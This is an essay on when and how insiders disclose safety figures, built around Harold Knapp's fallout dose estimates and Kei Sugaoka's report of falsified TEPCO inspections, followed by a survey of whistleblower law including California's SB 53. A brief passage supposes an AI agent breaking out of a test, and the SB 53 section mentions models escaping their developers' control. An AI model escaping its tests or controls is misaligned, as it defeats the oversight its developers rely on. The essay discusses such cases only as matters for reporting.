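An insider who has found a real conflict between a safety figure and the official account still has to decide when to disclose it, whom to tell and how much to include. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether to go public. The other choices mattered a great deal to Harold Knapp of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for General Electric (GE). Knapp argued inside the AEC, which had issued the official reassurances, while Sugaoka wrote to a regulator.

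### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard account of when an employee may go public and when the employee must. TU Delft sets out the conditions in its course material. Going public is permissible if:

1. the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. the employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective;
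3. the employee has tried the other internal procedures, or as many of them as the danger makes reasonable.

It becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. the employee has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm at an acceptable cost.

Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* lists all five as conditions for permission. This rule is much stricter than De George's because it bars an employee without documents from speaking, which De George would allow.

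De George's leniency makes sense for a warning, which readers can discount as one person's opinion, but less sense for a number. A dose or a failure rate looks precise even when it rests on guesses, so an insider who publishes one without explaining the method may mislead people. Some form of the evidence condition ought to apply before insiders publish safety figures, but not before they report them confidentially to someone who can check them.

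The rule about trying internal channels first also has exceptions. EBSCO cites immediate danger and cases where an internal report would give the employer a chance to remove or cover up evidence.

### Davis's objection

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that De George's theory doesn't fit what people know about whistleblowers. De George treats them like bystanders who should help a stranger if they can do so with little sacrifice, but most whistleblowers are involved in what they report and suffer greatly for reporting it. Many reveal fraud or deceit that injures nobody. Whistleblowers also often fail to prevent the harm they report. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and testified to the presidential commission after the crew had died.

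Davis proposed that the duty to disclose comes from complicity. Employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation, believe that the organisation is doing serious wrong, and believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

De George's theory can answer part of this. It allows people to accept a heavy burden, and it requires good reason to expect success, which a whistleblower can have and still fail. The missing harm is a more serious problem for the theory, particularly when an insider holds data about an exposure that has already happened.

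### Knapp's estimate

Knapp, a mathematician in the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch, was in that position. Before 1958 the AEC hardly measured iodine-131 in milk. Its monitors near the Nevada test site measured gamma radiation outdoors, and the AEC maintained that the public had been safe because those readings stayed within its guidelines. According to Jessee's *Radiation Ecologies* (2013), a congressional committee asked the AEC in 1959 for a report on short-lived fallout, and Knapp wrote it.

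A small nuclear test called Small Boy, on 14 July 1962, provided gamma readings and milk samples from the same places. Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, used them to work out how much iodine in milk went with a given gamma reading. Milk from nearby cows peaked at roughly 25,000 to 100,000 picocuries of iodine-131 per litre for each milliroentgen per hour measured three feet above open ground 24 hours after the explosion. (A picocurie is a thousandth of a nanocurie.) The iodine level peaked about four days after the fallout landed and then halved about every five days.

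Knapp converted the milk level to a thyroid dose in rads with the formula

$$D = 1.71\times 10^{-4}\;\frac{L\,T\,f\,I_0}{M}$$

where *L* is the litres of milk drunk per day, *T* the days in which the iodine in the milk halves, *f* the share of swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, and *M* the weight of the thyroid in grams. *I*₀ is a notional starting level, in picocuries per litre, about a third higher than the peak. Suppose that milk peaks at 200,000 picocuries per litre, so that *I*₀ is about 267,000, and that a baby with a 2-gram thyroid drinks a litre a day. With *T* at 5 days and *f* at 0.3, the dose is 34 rads. Knapp saw evidence that milk had reached that level in a few rural areas east of Salt Lake City after Small Boy. The highest level that the official monitors had sampled was 9,000.

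Knapp then applied the ratio to tests for which only gamma readings existed. After a 1953 explosion code-named Harry, monitors near St George, Utah, recorded 16 milliroentgens an hour at 36 hours, which Knapp corrected to 27 at 24 hours. Applying the ratio gave an estimate of 675,000 to 2.7 million picocuries per litre of milk. In March 1963 Knapp estimated the resulting dose to an infant's thyroid at 76 to 380 rads.

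These doses don't quite match the paper's own conversion factors of 3.6 to 18 rads per milliroentgen an hour. With those factors, a reading of 27 gives 97 to 486 rads, while Knapp's range fits a reading of 21. By September the estimate was 120 to 440 rads for an infant who drank a litre a day for three weeks. A citizens' group in St Louis independently estimated 100 to 700. A Utah scientist got 68 by a method its author considered less reliable.

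Jessee compares Knapp's range with the AEC's limit of 3.9 roentgens a quarter, but that limit was for external radiation, so the two aren't strictly comparable. A better comparison is with the guide the Federal Radiation Council issued soon afterwards, which called for protective action at 30 rads to an infant's thyroid. Even the bottom of Knapp's September range, 120 rads, is four times that.

The comparison between the two routes of exposure was more damaging to the AEC than the St George figure, because it meant that the AEC's readings could all be correct and still be a very poor guide to the dose to children. Knapp calculated that a one-year-old's thyroid could receive 60 to 240 times as much radiation from milk as from fallout on the ground. Four days after a test, a monitor in the field might be unable to tell the fallout from natural background while local milk held 1,000 to 5,000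 picocuries per litre.

### The objections inside the AEC

In September 1962, Knapp sent a report on radioiodine to Charles Dunham, director of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine. The catalogue entry for *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962* describes it as "official use only". A fuller version followed in June 1963, and the Division of Operational Safety opposed it.

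Gordon Dunning, the division's deputy director, wrote a memo about it on 14 June. He quoted a staff member's remark that the AEC had been telling the world its operations were safe and "now it appears that this may not be so", and asked how the press and public would react if the staff talked like that. The director, Nathan Woodruff, at first passed on only the technical comments. Three days later, in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*, he sent Dunham the whole memo and endorsed all of it.

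There were technical reasons to doubt the dose estimate, many of them in Knapp's own paper, but the likely reaction of the press was not a valid reason. The ratio came mainly from one small device on a 10-foot wooden tower, whereas Harry was a 32-kiloton bomb on a 300-foot tower. Weapon design, rain, the type of pasture and the cows' other feed could all change the ratio. Gamma readings by two monitoring groups seemed to differ by a factor of two or three. In one official air sample, iodine-131 supposedly made up 26% of the radioactivity, when theory allowed 1% at most.

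Knapp replied to Dunham on 27 June, by then writing on the notepaper of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body at the Pentagon. He complained that colleagues had begun to doubt the theory only when someone applied it to past tests, and that they had all been "missing the obvious in a haystack for over 10 years". A special committee of five scientists was also reviewing the paper.

Congress printed Knapp's report in the record of its fallout hearings that August. *Nature* published a version in May 1964, twenty months after the first memo to Dunham, about as long as Marston waited for a journal. The AEC also issued the work as a technical report, *Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids Following a Single Deposition*. Its abstract mentions that Knapp checked calculated doses against iodine measured directly in the thyroids of people on Utah dairy farms, but it gives no figure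 for St George.

### What Knapp gained and lost by staying inside

Knapp gained access to monitoring records and to people who could challenge the method. A newspaper could have printed the St George estimate, but it couldn't have sent monitors to sample milk. Only the AEC could carry out the March paper's recommendations, such as listing every family cow within 150 miles of the test site and warning owners when gamma readings passed a set level.

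This caused a delay and gave officials with a stake in the AEC's reputation a chance to object before the public saw anything. The delay probably didn't expose more infants to fallout from open-air tests in Nevada, because the last of those tests took place three days after Small Boy. But it used up time in which researchers could have traced the children of the 1950s and asked their parents how much milk the children drank. For many of the children, their parents' memories were the only record of what they ate and drank.

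*NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (National Cancer Institute, 1997) describes a reconstruction of iodine-131 exposure from 90 tests. Its national average of 2 rads doesn't contradict Knapp's estimate of 120 to 440 rads, which was for infants in one town who drank a lot of local milk after one explosion. Children in the five most exposed counties are a closer comparison. CancerNetwork reports that they received three to seven times the local average of 12 to 16 rads, which works out to 36 to 112 rads over the whole test era.

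Knapp's range for a single test begins just above that. The 1997 study therefore supports the claim that milk gave some children large doses, but it can't confirm the figure for St George, because the five counties are in Idaho and Montana. Its estimates for individuals are also very uncertain. Jessee tried the institute's online calculator for a Montana boy, born in 1950, who drank up to three glasses of milk a day, and got a range of 10 to 190 rads.

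### Sugaoka's letter

In 1989 inspectors found cracks in the steam dryer of reactor 1 at Tokyo Electric Power's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The dryer removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. Sugaoka, who had worked on inspections at the plant for GE, believed TEPCO was concealing the damage. The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan’s Nuclear Collusion* (2011) points out that exposure could have forced the company to make costly repairs.

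Eleven years later, Sugaoka wrote to the ministry that regulated nuclear power. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the tip-offs said TEPCO had falsified inspection records and edited videotapes to hide the repair work. The dates below come from TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* and The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2000 | Sugaoka sends a letter with his real name and address |
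| 4–5 July 2000 | The ministry asks TEPCO, which says it cannot confirm the problem |
| September 2000 | Inspectors visit the reactor and find nothing |
| 25 December 2000 | The ministry sends TEPCO papers that include Sugaoka's name and signature |
| June 2001 | The regulator suggests that TEPCO ask GE for information |
| July 2001 | GE replies that the person then in charge has left the company |
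| May 2002 | GE tells TEPCO that there may be 24 more cases |
| 29 August 2002 | The regulator publishes 29 suspected cases |

The government had been saying that it gave priority to protecting the informant, but TEPCO had the name for 20 months before the public heard of the case. The New York Times reports that the leak effectively shut Sugaoka out of the industry.

To investigate whether TEPCO had lied, officials relied mostly on TEPCO's own answers for eleven months. GE had its own inspection records, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that GE did not know for a long time that one of its employees had gone to the regulator. A mistake about the location may also have slowed the inquiry. A second allegation, about a missing Allen wrench, named reactor 1, and this wasn't corrected until May 2002, when a letter from GE established that the incident had happened at reactor 3. It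 isn't clear who made the mistake.

A Japanese newspaper quoted in *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* accused the ministry of conspiring with the company to cover up the matter. The regulator's repeated requests, listed in TEPCO's chronology, suggest slowness and deference more than a decision to do nothing. But TEPCO wrote the chronology, and neither slowness nor deference excuses handing over the insider's name. The regulator also had a conflict of interest, because it belonged to the ministry in charge of nuclear policy and was itself responsible for policy on recycling nuclear fuel.

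### What happened to the plants

Five senior TEPCO figures, including the chairman and the president, announced their resignations within days of publication. The regulator ordered other nuclear operators to check for similar false reports, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). There was also concern that eight reactors might still contain cracked parts.

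The checks soon found more problems. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* describes unreported cracks at plants belonging to two other companies, and further TEPCO cases in which Hitachi and Toshiba had done the inspections, so the problems extended well beyond GE's work. The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002) reports that in October about ten employees of TEPCO and Hitachi admitted to manipulating tests, and that one reactor faced a year's closure. By April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

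In its preliminary findings on the original 29 cases, the regulator said that six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, five involved neglect or falsification, and four showed a poor attitude to safety. It found no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE. The regulator also said that none of the 29 would have a serious direct effect on safety, but NIRS notes that this assessment relied on TEPCO's own calculation.

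Anyone with both the English and Japanese versions of one inspection report could see the clearest evidence without any calculation. The English version included signs of cracks in a core shroud, the steel cylinder around the fuel, but the Japanese version left them out. TEPCO's own list of cases includes this omission.

### How the two theories handle these cases

De George's conditions fit Knapp's case poorly. The children had already received their doses, so publication could not prevent the harm, and the theory gives no duty to reveal it even though the public had a strong interest in knowing. Davis's theory fits the case better because Knapp worked for the agency whose reassurance was wrong, and shelving the report indefinitely would have helped to sustain that reassurance. Knapp could still reasonably wait while a genuine review was under way.

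Sugaoka's case also fits Davis's account. It is uncertain whether the hidden cracks put anyone in danger, but GE's inspections had helped produce the false records. Reporting internally was unlikely to work because Sugaoka's employer, GE, was working for the company that wanted the cracks hidden. GE later suspended four employees during its own investigation.

But complicity can't explain every duty to disclose. Most people would expect an engineer who comes across another department's falsified log to report it, even though that engineer contributed nothing to it. Davis's requirement that the beliefs be true is also hard to apply in practice. Sugaoka couldn't have known in 2000 which allegations would hold up, and so couldn't have been sure of having a duty. Neither theory gives much guidance on whom to tell.

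### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | Power to act | Technical competence | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal office | High if managers agree | Usually the highest | Colleagues know the source | Days, or never |
| Regulator | Can order inspections and closures | High, but may rely on the company's figures | Rules may promise it, and officials may break them | Months to years |
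| Legislature | Can call witnesses, publish evidence and change the law | Depends on staff | Good in closed session, none in open hearings | Weeks to months |
| Outside evaluator | Little beyond publishing | High | Depends on its contract with the organisation | Weeks, if it already has access |
| Journal | None | High | Authors normally give their names | Months to years |
| Press | Indirect, through public pressure | Uneven | Usually strong | Days |

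These values are typical, and a particular office may be much better or worse. The ministry that received Sugaoka's letter had ample power to act but took almost 26 months to tell the public.

A recipient's independence matters at least as much as its powers. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, warns that extending an intelligence agency's secrecy to its overseers just creates another layer of people whom nobody observes. Something similar happened with the Rainier test. A congressional committee had heard about the Alaskan record in closed session, yet the AEC still published the wrong distance. A confidential disclosure can do a lot of good, but the insider should ask what the recipient will do if the organisation denies it.

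For most measurements, it seems sensible to first tell someone who can check the number in confidence, and then someone who can act on it. If the first recipient depends on the organisation, as METR depends on AI companies for access, a second recipient with different interests is a useful safeguard. Fukushima prefecture officials, for example, had strong reason to press for answers about the plant, but they learned of the allegations only in August 2002. Sending copies widely is legally risky because the law protects reports to only some of these recipients.

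### What to leave out

An insider can test whether a detail is necessary by deleting it and trying to recompute the figure. If the calculation still gives the same figure, the insider can leave the detail out.

Knapp's dose formula uses no secret information about the bomb. It uses the iodine in the milk, the amount the child drank and some facts about the thyroid. Estimating the iodine level in milk for an old test also requires a gamma reading and the time of the explosion, but not the bomb's yield or design. In the *Lucky Dragon* case, however, no one could use the uranium in the ash to explain the contamination without giving away the bomb's design.

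Personal data are easy to overlook. Knapp wanted monitors to record the names and ages of people who drank milk from contaminated pastures. A published dose table needs the ages but not the names. Place names can identify people too, and several of the places in Knapp's paper were single ranches, where anyone local would know the family. Giving the distance and direction from the test site instead of the name would protect the families, but it would make it harder to repeat the measurement on the same pasture.

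In AI development, evidence of a safety problem often contains dangerous details. For example, a transcript of an agent breaking out of a test may include working instructions for attacking real software. To report how often this happened, an insider needs only the number of escapes, the model version and the rule for deciding what counted as an escape. The insider can give the details of the attack to a recipient who has the skill to examine them and can store them securely.

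Sometimes the deletions would leave too little to support the figure. The insider can then give the full record to a confidential recipient and publish a shorter version, noting what kind of material is missing. The insider can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. If the file comes out later, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the hash was published.

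### What anonymity costs

An insider can sign a disclosure publicly, give their name only to the recipient, or remain anonymous. How much credibility an unsigned disclosure loses depends on what it contains. An unsigned copy of both versions of TEPCO's inspection report would have been almost as useful as a signed one if someone could obtain the originals from GE. An unsigned claim that managers had ordered the tape edited would have been worth much less, because the ministry couldn't have asked the writer how they knew.

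Because Sugaoka signed his letter, officials could ask him questions, and they did talk with him. But his safety then depended on their discretion. Leaving the letter unsigned might not have protected him much, since few people had been close enough to the 1989 inspection to write it. Anyone considering anonymity would do well to count how many others had access to the same data.

Eisaku Sato, then governor of Fukushima, says that on 29 August 2002 the prefectural office received a fax in which an informant inside the regulator alleged years of tampering by TEPCO. The regulator published its 29 cases that day, so the prefecture didn't have to decide whether to trust the fax, but anonymous sources can rarely count on such quick confirmation.

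### Too early and too late

An insider trying to avoid releasing a weak result too early may release a sound one too late, and vice versa. Which mistake is worse depends largely on whether people can still do something about the danger.

For fresh fallout, they can, but not for long. Knapp's formula treats milk as contaminated from the second day after the fallout lands, with the level then halving about every five days. The share of a child's dose that still lies ahead on day *t* is therefore roughly

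$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t-2)/5}$$

A warning on day 7 can prevent half of the dose, but a warning on day 22 can prevent only about 6%. The precaution is also cheap. When iodine levels rose in Salt Lake City's milk in 1962, Utah's public health director urged producers to switch their animals to dry feed. Because a false alarm would do little harm, even a doubtful reading is worth reporting at once, with its uncertainty stated.

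No warning in 1963 could reduce the 1953 doses, however, so Knapp had time to get the estimate right. The mismatch in the March paper would have been easy to attack if a newspaper had printed it. Likewise, an insider who announced 29 proven falsifications at TEPCO in August 2002 would have had to retract almost half of them two weeks later, which would have drawn attention away from the real cracks.

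But checking can go on too long. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997) says that the National Cancer Institute's study took 14 years and put children's exposure at 15 to 70 times what Congress had previously heard. A congressional investigation, reproduced in part in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*, blamed management failures and said the report still didn't meaningfully inform the public. Reconstructing doses county by county takes years, but the basic warning, that children who drank fresh milk near the test site could have received large thyroid doses, had been in *Nature* since 1964. Doctors could have started examining those children's thyroids without a dose for every county.

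## What the law protects and where it stops

Harold Knapp had no whistleblower statute to rely on in 1963. Congress first protected nuclear workers who report safety problems in 1978, and California gave AI company staff similar protection in 2025. An insider with an accurate and important figure can still fall outside these laws, because coverage depends on the insider's job, the subject of the report and who receives it. The laws mostly forbid only retaliation by an employer. Secrecy law separately determines whether the state can prosecute the insider.

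### Four questions that decide protection

Whether the law protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what it is about, who receives it and whether the insider is as sure as the law requires. An insider who fails any one of these tests usually loses protection.

Nearly every whistleblower law covers employees. Many leave out contractors and outside evaluators, who do much of the safety testing in AI.

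Some laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, while others also protect reports of danger. The difference matters a lot for safety data, because a measurement can show that something is dangerous without showing that anyone broke a law. American laws that protect reports of danger usually require the danger to be "substantial and specific." Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

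The permitted recipients normally include a supervisor and some government bodies. They rarely include reporters, at least for private-sector staff.

Most modern laws require a reasonable belief, which can turn out to be wrong as long as someone with the same knowledge could sensibly have reached the same conclusion. Davis's theory of complicity is stricter because it also requires the whistleblower's beliefs to be true. A few provisions require only good faith, meaning an honest belief, even a poorly founded one.

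An insider who meets all four conditions and is then dismissed still has to link the dismissal to the disclosure. Section 211, the main American law for nuclear workers, and California's AI law both make this easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. The worker has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. This is sensible because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

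### Nuclear workers in the United States

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers private-sector workers in nuclear power and nuclear weapons, as well as federal employees of the NRC and the Energy Department, according to Whistleblower Network News' *What Federal Laws Protect Nuclear Whistleblowers?* OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles complaints, publishes the text in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. An employer may not penalise a worker for telling the employer about an alleged violation of the nuclear statutes, for refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out the illegality, or for testifying before Congress. Under the NRC's rule, reproduced in the eCFR, workers may also tell the Commission about possible violations of its requirements.

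A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §5851*, the worker may start again in federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision within a year and the worker didn't cause the delay.

Section 211 covers disclosures about lawbreaking, but that includes violations of NRC rules, which govern almost everything at a nuclear plant. One rule requires companies to give the Commission information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. Someone in Sugaoka's position at an American plant who told the NRC about falsified inspection records would therefore be reporting a possible violation. Knapp's finding about milk would fit the section much less well, because the AEC had kept within its own guidelines. Someone with a similar finding today might reveal a serious danger to children but be unable to name a requirement that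 anyone had broken.

Two other sets of rules would fit Knapp's case better. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a substantial and specific danger. The Energy Department's contractor rule, Part 708, gives similar protection to contractors' employees at the department's sites, including the weapons laboratories. These workers may report to the department, Congress, other officials who oversee the site, or their employer. But they have only 90 days to complain of retaliation, half the time section 211 allows.

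Neither section 211 nor Part 708 names reporters as recipients. A nuclear worker who talked to one would have to rely on general wording in section 211 about actions that carry out the purposes of the nuclear statutes. Government employees are in a better position. In 2003, shortly after the government warned of possible hijackings, federal air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that it planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. The Transportation Security Administration dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the court held that the agency's own regulation was not a law in this sense.

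### Classified safety data

MacLean would probably have lost if the flight information had been classified. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects a disclosure of classified information only if it goes to certain official recipients, such as an agency's inspector general.

Nuclear weapons data are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it secret. A scientist who works out a design feature from fallout may therefore create a secret by accident. Rotblat worked out a design feature from fallout too, but he was in London, where American law didn't apply to him.

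The executive order that governs most other American secrets forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Insiders with authorised access can formally challenge a classification on these grounds, but the same grounds are a poor defence for someone who decides alone that the classification was improper and sends the document to a newspaper. Removing the secret details is usually safer than disputing whether they should be classified.

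### The acquittal of Alexander Nikitin

Russian law takes a different approach, at least on paper, because it makes some subjects impossible to classify. Alexander Nikitin's trial tested this.

Nikitin, a nuclear engineer, served on Soviet submarines and then inspected nuclear safety for the defence ministry until 1992. He later helped Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, write a report on radioactive waste, discarded reactors and submarine accidents in Russia's Northern Fleet. The FSB, the Russian security service, arrested him in February 1996, accused him of treason and revealing state secrets, and held him for ten months.

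Military experts for the prosecution identified passages that they considered secret. The defence replied that the information was already public and tried to match the disputed passages to open publications. Bellona could help because its report cited sources. An insider who keeps a note of where each fact came from is much better placed than one who has to reconstruct it in prison. But open sources don't always settle the matter, because a prosecutor can argue that an insider's report confirms what had only been a rumour, or that individually harmless facts reveal a secret when combined.

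The defence also relied on Article 7 of the Russian law on state secrets, which bars officials from classifying information about the state of the environment or about accidents that threaten people's safety. The constitution adds a right to reliable environmental information and makes officials liable for concealing dangers to life or health. These rules plainly cover leaking reactors and badly stored waste, but they may not cover technical details of a submarine's reactor, even if those details help to explain an accident.

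The prosecution's weakest point was its use of secret defence ministry decrees to define what was secret. Some of these decrees did not exist when Nikitin was writing. In October 1998 the St Petersburg City Court found the charges too vague and sent the case back for more investigation. It acquitted Nikitin on 29 December 1999, holding that the constitution barred prosecution under secret and retroactive decrees. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000 and in September rejected a final attempt to reopen the case.

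The ban on classifying environmental hazards was important in Nikitin's case, but it probably couldn't have won the case by itself, since the prosecution also objected to military and technical details. Nikitin was acquitted on every charge, but he spent more than four and a half years as a defendant. The ban also didn't make later disclosures safe. Grigory Pasko, a naval journalist who had reported on the Pacific Fleet's dumping of radioactive waste, received a four-year sentence for treason in 2001. The court convicted him over notes from a meeting of naval commanders, which it could treat as a military matter.

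The case against Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, was shorter. In 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in a newspaper that Russia had developed a new type of nerve agent while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov, held a closed trial in early 1994 and dropped the case that March. His job had included looking for chemical traces outside the institute, and he had found dangerous contamination. But the article's main accusation concerned weapons policy, so his case is closer to the Pentagon Papers case than to Marston's.

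### OpenAI's exit agreements

In AI development, contracts have so far been a bigger obstacle to disclosure than state secrecy. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned, depended on it. William Saunders, who had resigned that February, told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity and that those who signed had to keep the agreement itself secret, according to San Francisco Public Press.

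Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. After journalists reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise.

The threat was powerful because OpenAI was a private company, so its staff couldn't sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for sales that the company organised. An employee might therefore comply with the company's wishes for years after leaving.

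In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to promise not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI bill that the governor vetoed.

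The letter warned of dangers up to human extinction but named no test result, model or incident, so readers had nothing to check. The signers' contracts partly explain why. By June most former OpenAI staff could criticise the company freely, but they still had a duty of confidentiality that covered internal data, so publishing a failure rate would have risked a lawsuit.

Two of the signers gave more detail elsewhere. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. That September, Saunders told the Senate that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Both claims rested on the signers' word, but an investigator could have followed them up. The letter was vague, but probably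 not because the signers had nothing to report.

Other industries have rules against such contracts. One NRC regulation, for companies that ship radioactive material, bans any employment or settlement agreement that would discourage a worker from giving the agency safety information (FindLaw, *Employee protection*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, treats imposing such an agreement as a violation even if it never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They argue that making a clause unenforceable is not enough, because an employee deciding whether to speak often doesn't know the clause is unenforceable.

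### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". Other employees can report only what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Reports may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, according to the text on FindLaw.

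SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that nobody can reliably calculate such harm for a new technology, and that staff may stay silent because they are unsure whether a risk qualifies.

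A different part of the law may be more useful to an insider whose figure contradicts a published one. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a violation can report it to the authorities. The employee doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely, only that the statement was about that kind of risk.

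Legislators narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), an 11 September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower section among the amendments. According to the Public Press, early drafts had also covered board members and all employees, and the restrictive wording appeared between 2 and 5 September. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early version, complained that staff would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

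Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by saying that wider protection would invite abuse and that companies feared for their trade secrets and public image. The fear of exposure is a weak reason for leaving out contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues, not to the public, and it makes reports to officials exempt from the state's public records law, so a contractor who reported to the attorney general would expose few trade secrets.

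The law protects reports of catastrophic risks, which by definition have not happened yet. The Public Press's comparison table is wrong about these risks because it lists reports made before any harm has occurred as unprotected. The newspaper is right, though, that many smaller dangers remain outside the law until they lead to a violation.

It is also unclear which staff count as "covered". The institute suggests that the term could include anyone who works on information security, because it counts thefts of model weights that cause a loss of property as critical safety incidents. But the enacted text that AGORA reproduces mentions only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. A security engineer could still claim to be managing that risk, but this would be harder to argue.

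The internal channel is better designed, and Luskin (2025) credits the law for it in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Large developers must let covered staff report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in a report. However, staff can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if their identity leaks and the developer retaliates.

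The institute finds no requirement that reports to the attorney general be kept confidential. However, according to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law, the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 allows covered staff to use, must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. That is more protection than Sugaoka got in practice from the Japanese ministry, but it doesn't clearly extend to a later investigation.

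The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a large developer, with revenue of more than $500 million a year, earns in under eleven minutes. The employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, because a court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised report on employee disclosures, which should give the first official indication of how many people use the law.

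### New York

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this a notable departure from California's law and dates the section's removal to the March 2026 rewrite. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the removal as part of an earlier amendment.

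The omission matters less than it appears to because the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than SB 53 in most respects. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers former employees and independent contractors. Since January 2022, a worker has needed only a reasonable belief that the employer broke a law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The earlier version, quoted in a court decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, required an actual violation that also created such a danger.

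Section 740 has no 50-victim threshold, and the institute notes that it covers significant harm to even one person. But the worker generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. New York also has no equivalent of California's anonymous channel, and section 740 is of little use to someone who works in San Francisco.

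### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, volunteers and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. The institute thinks this protection would be valuable in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

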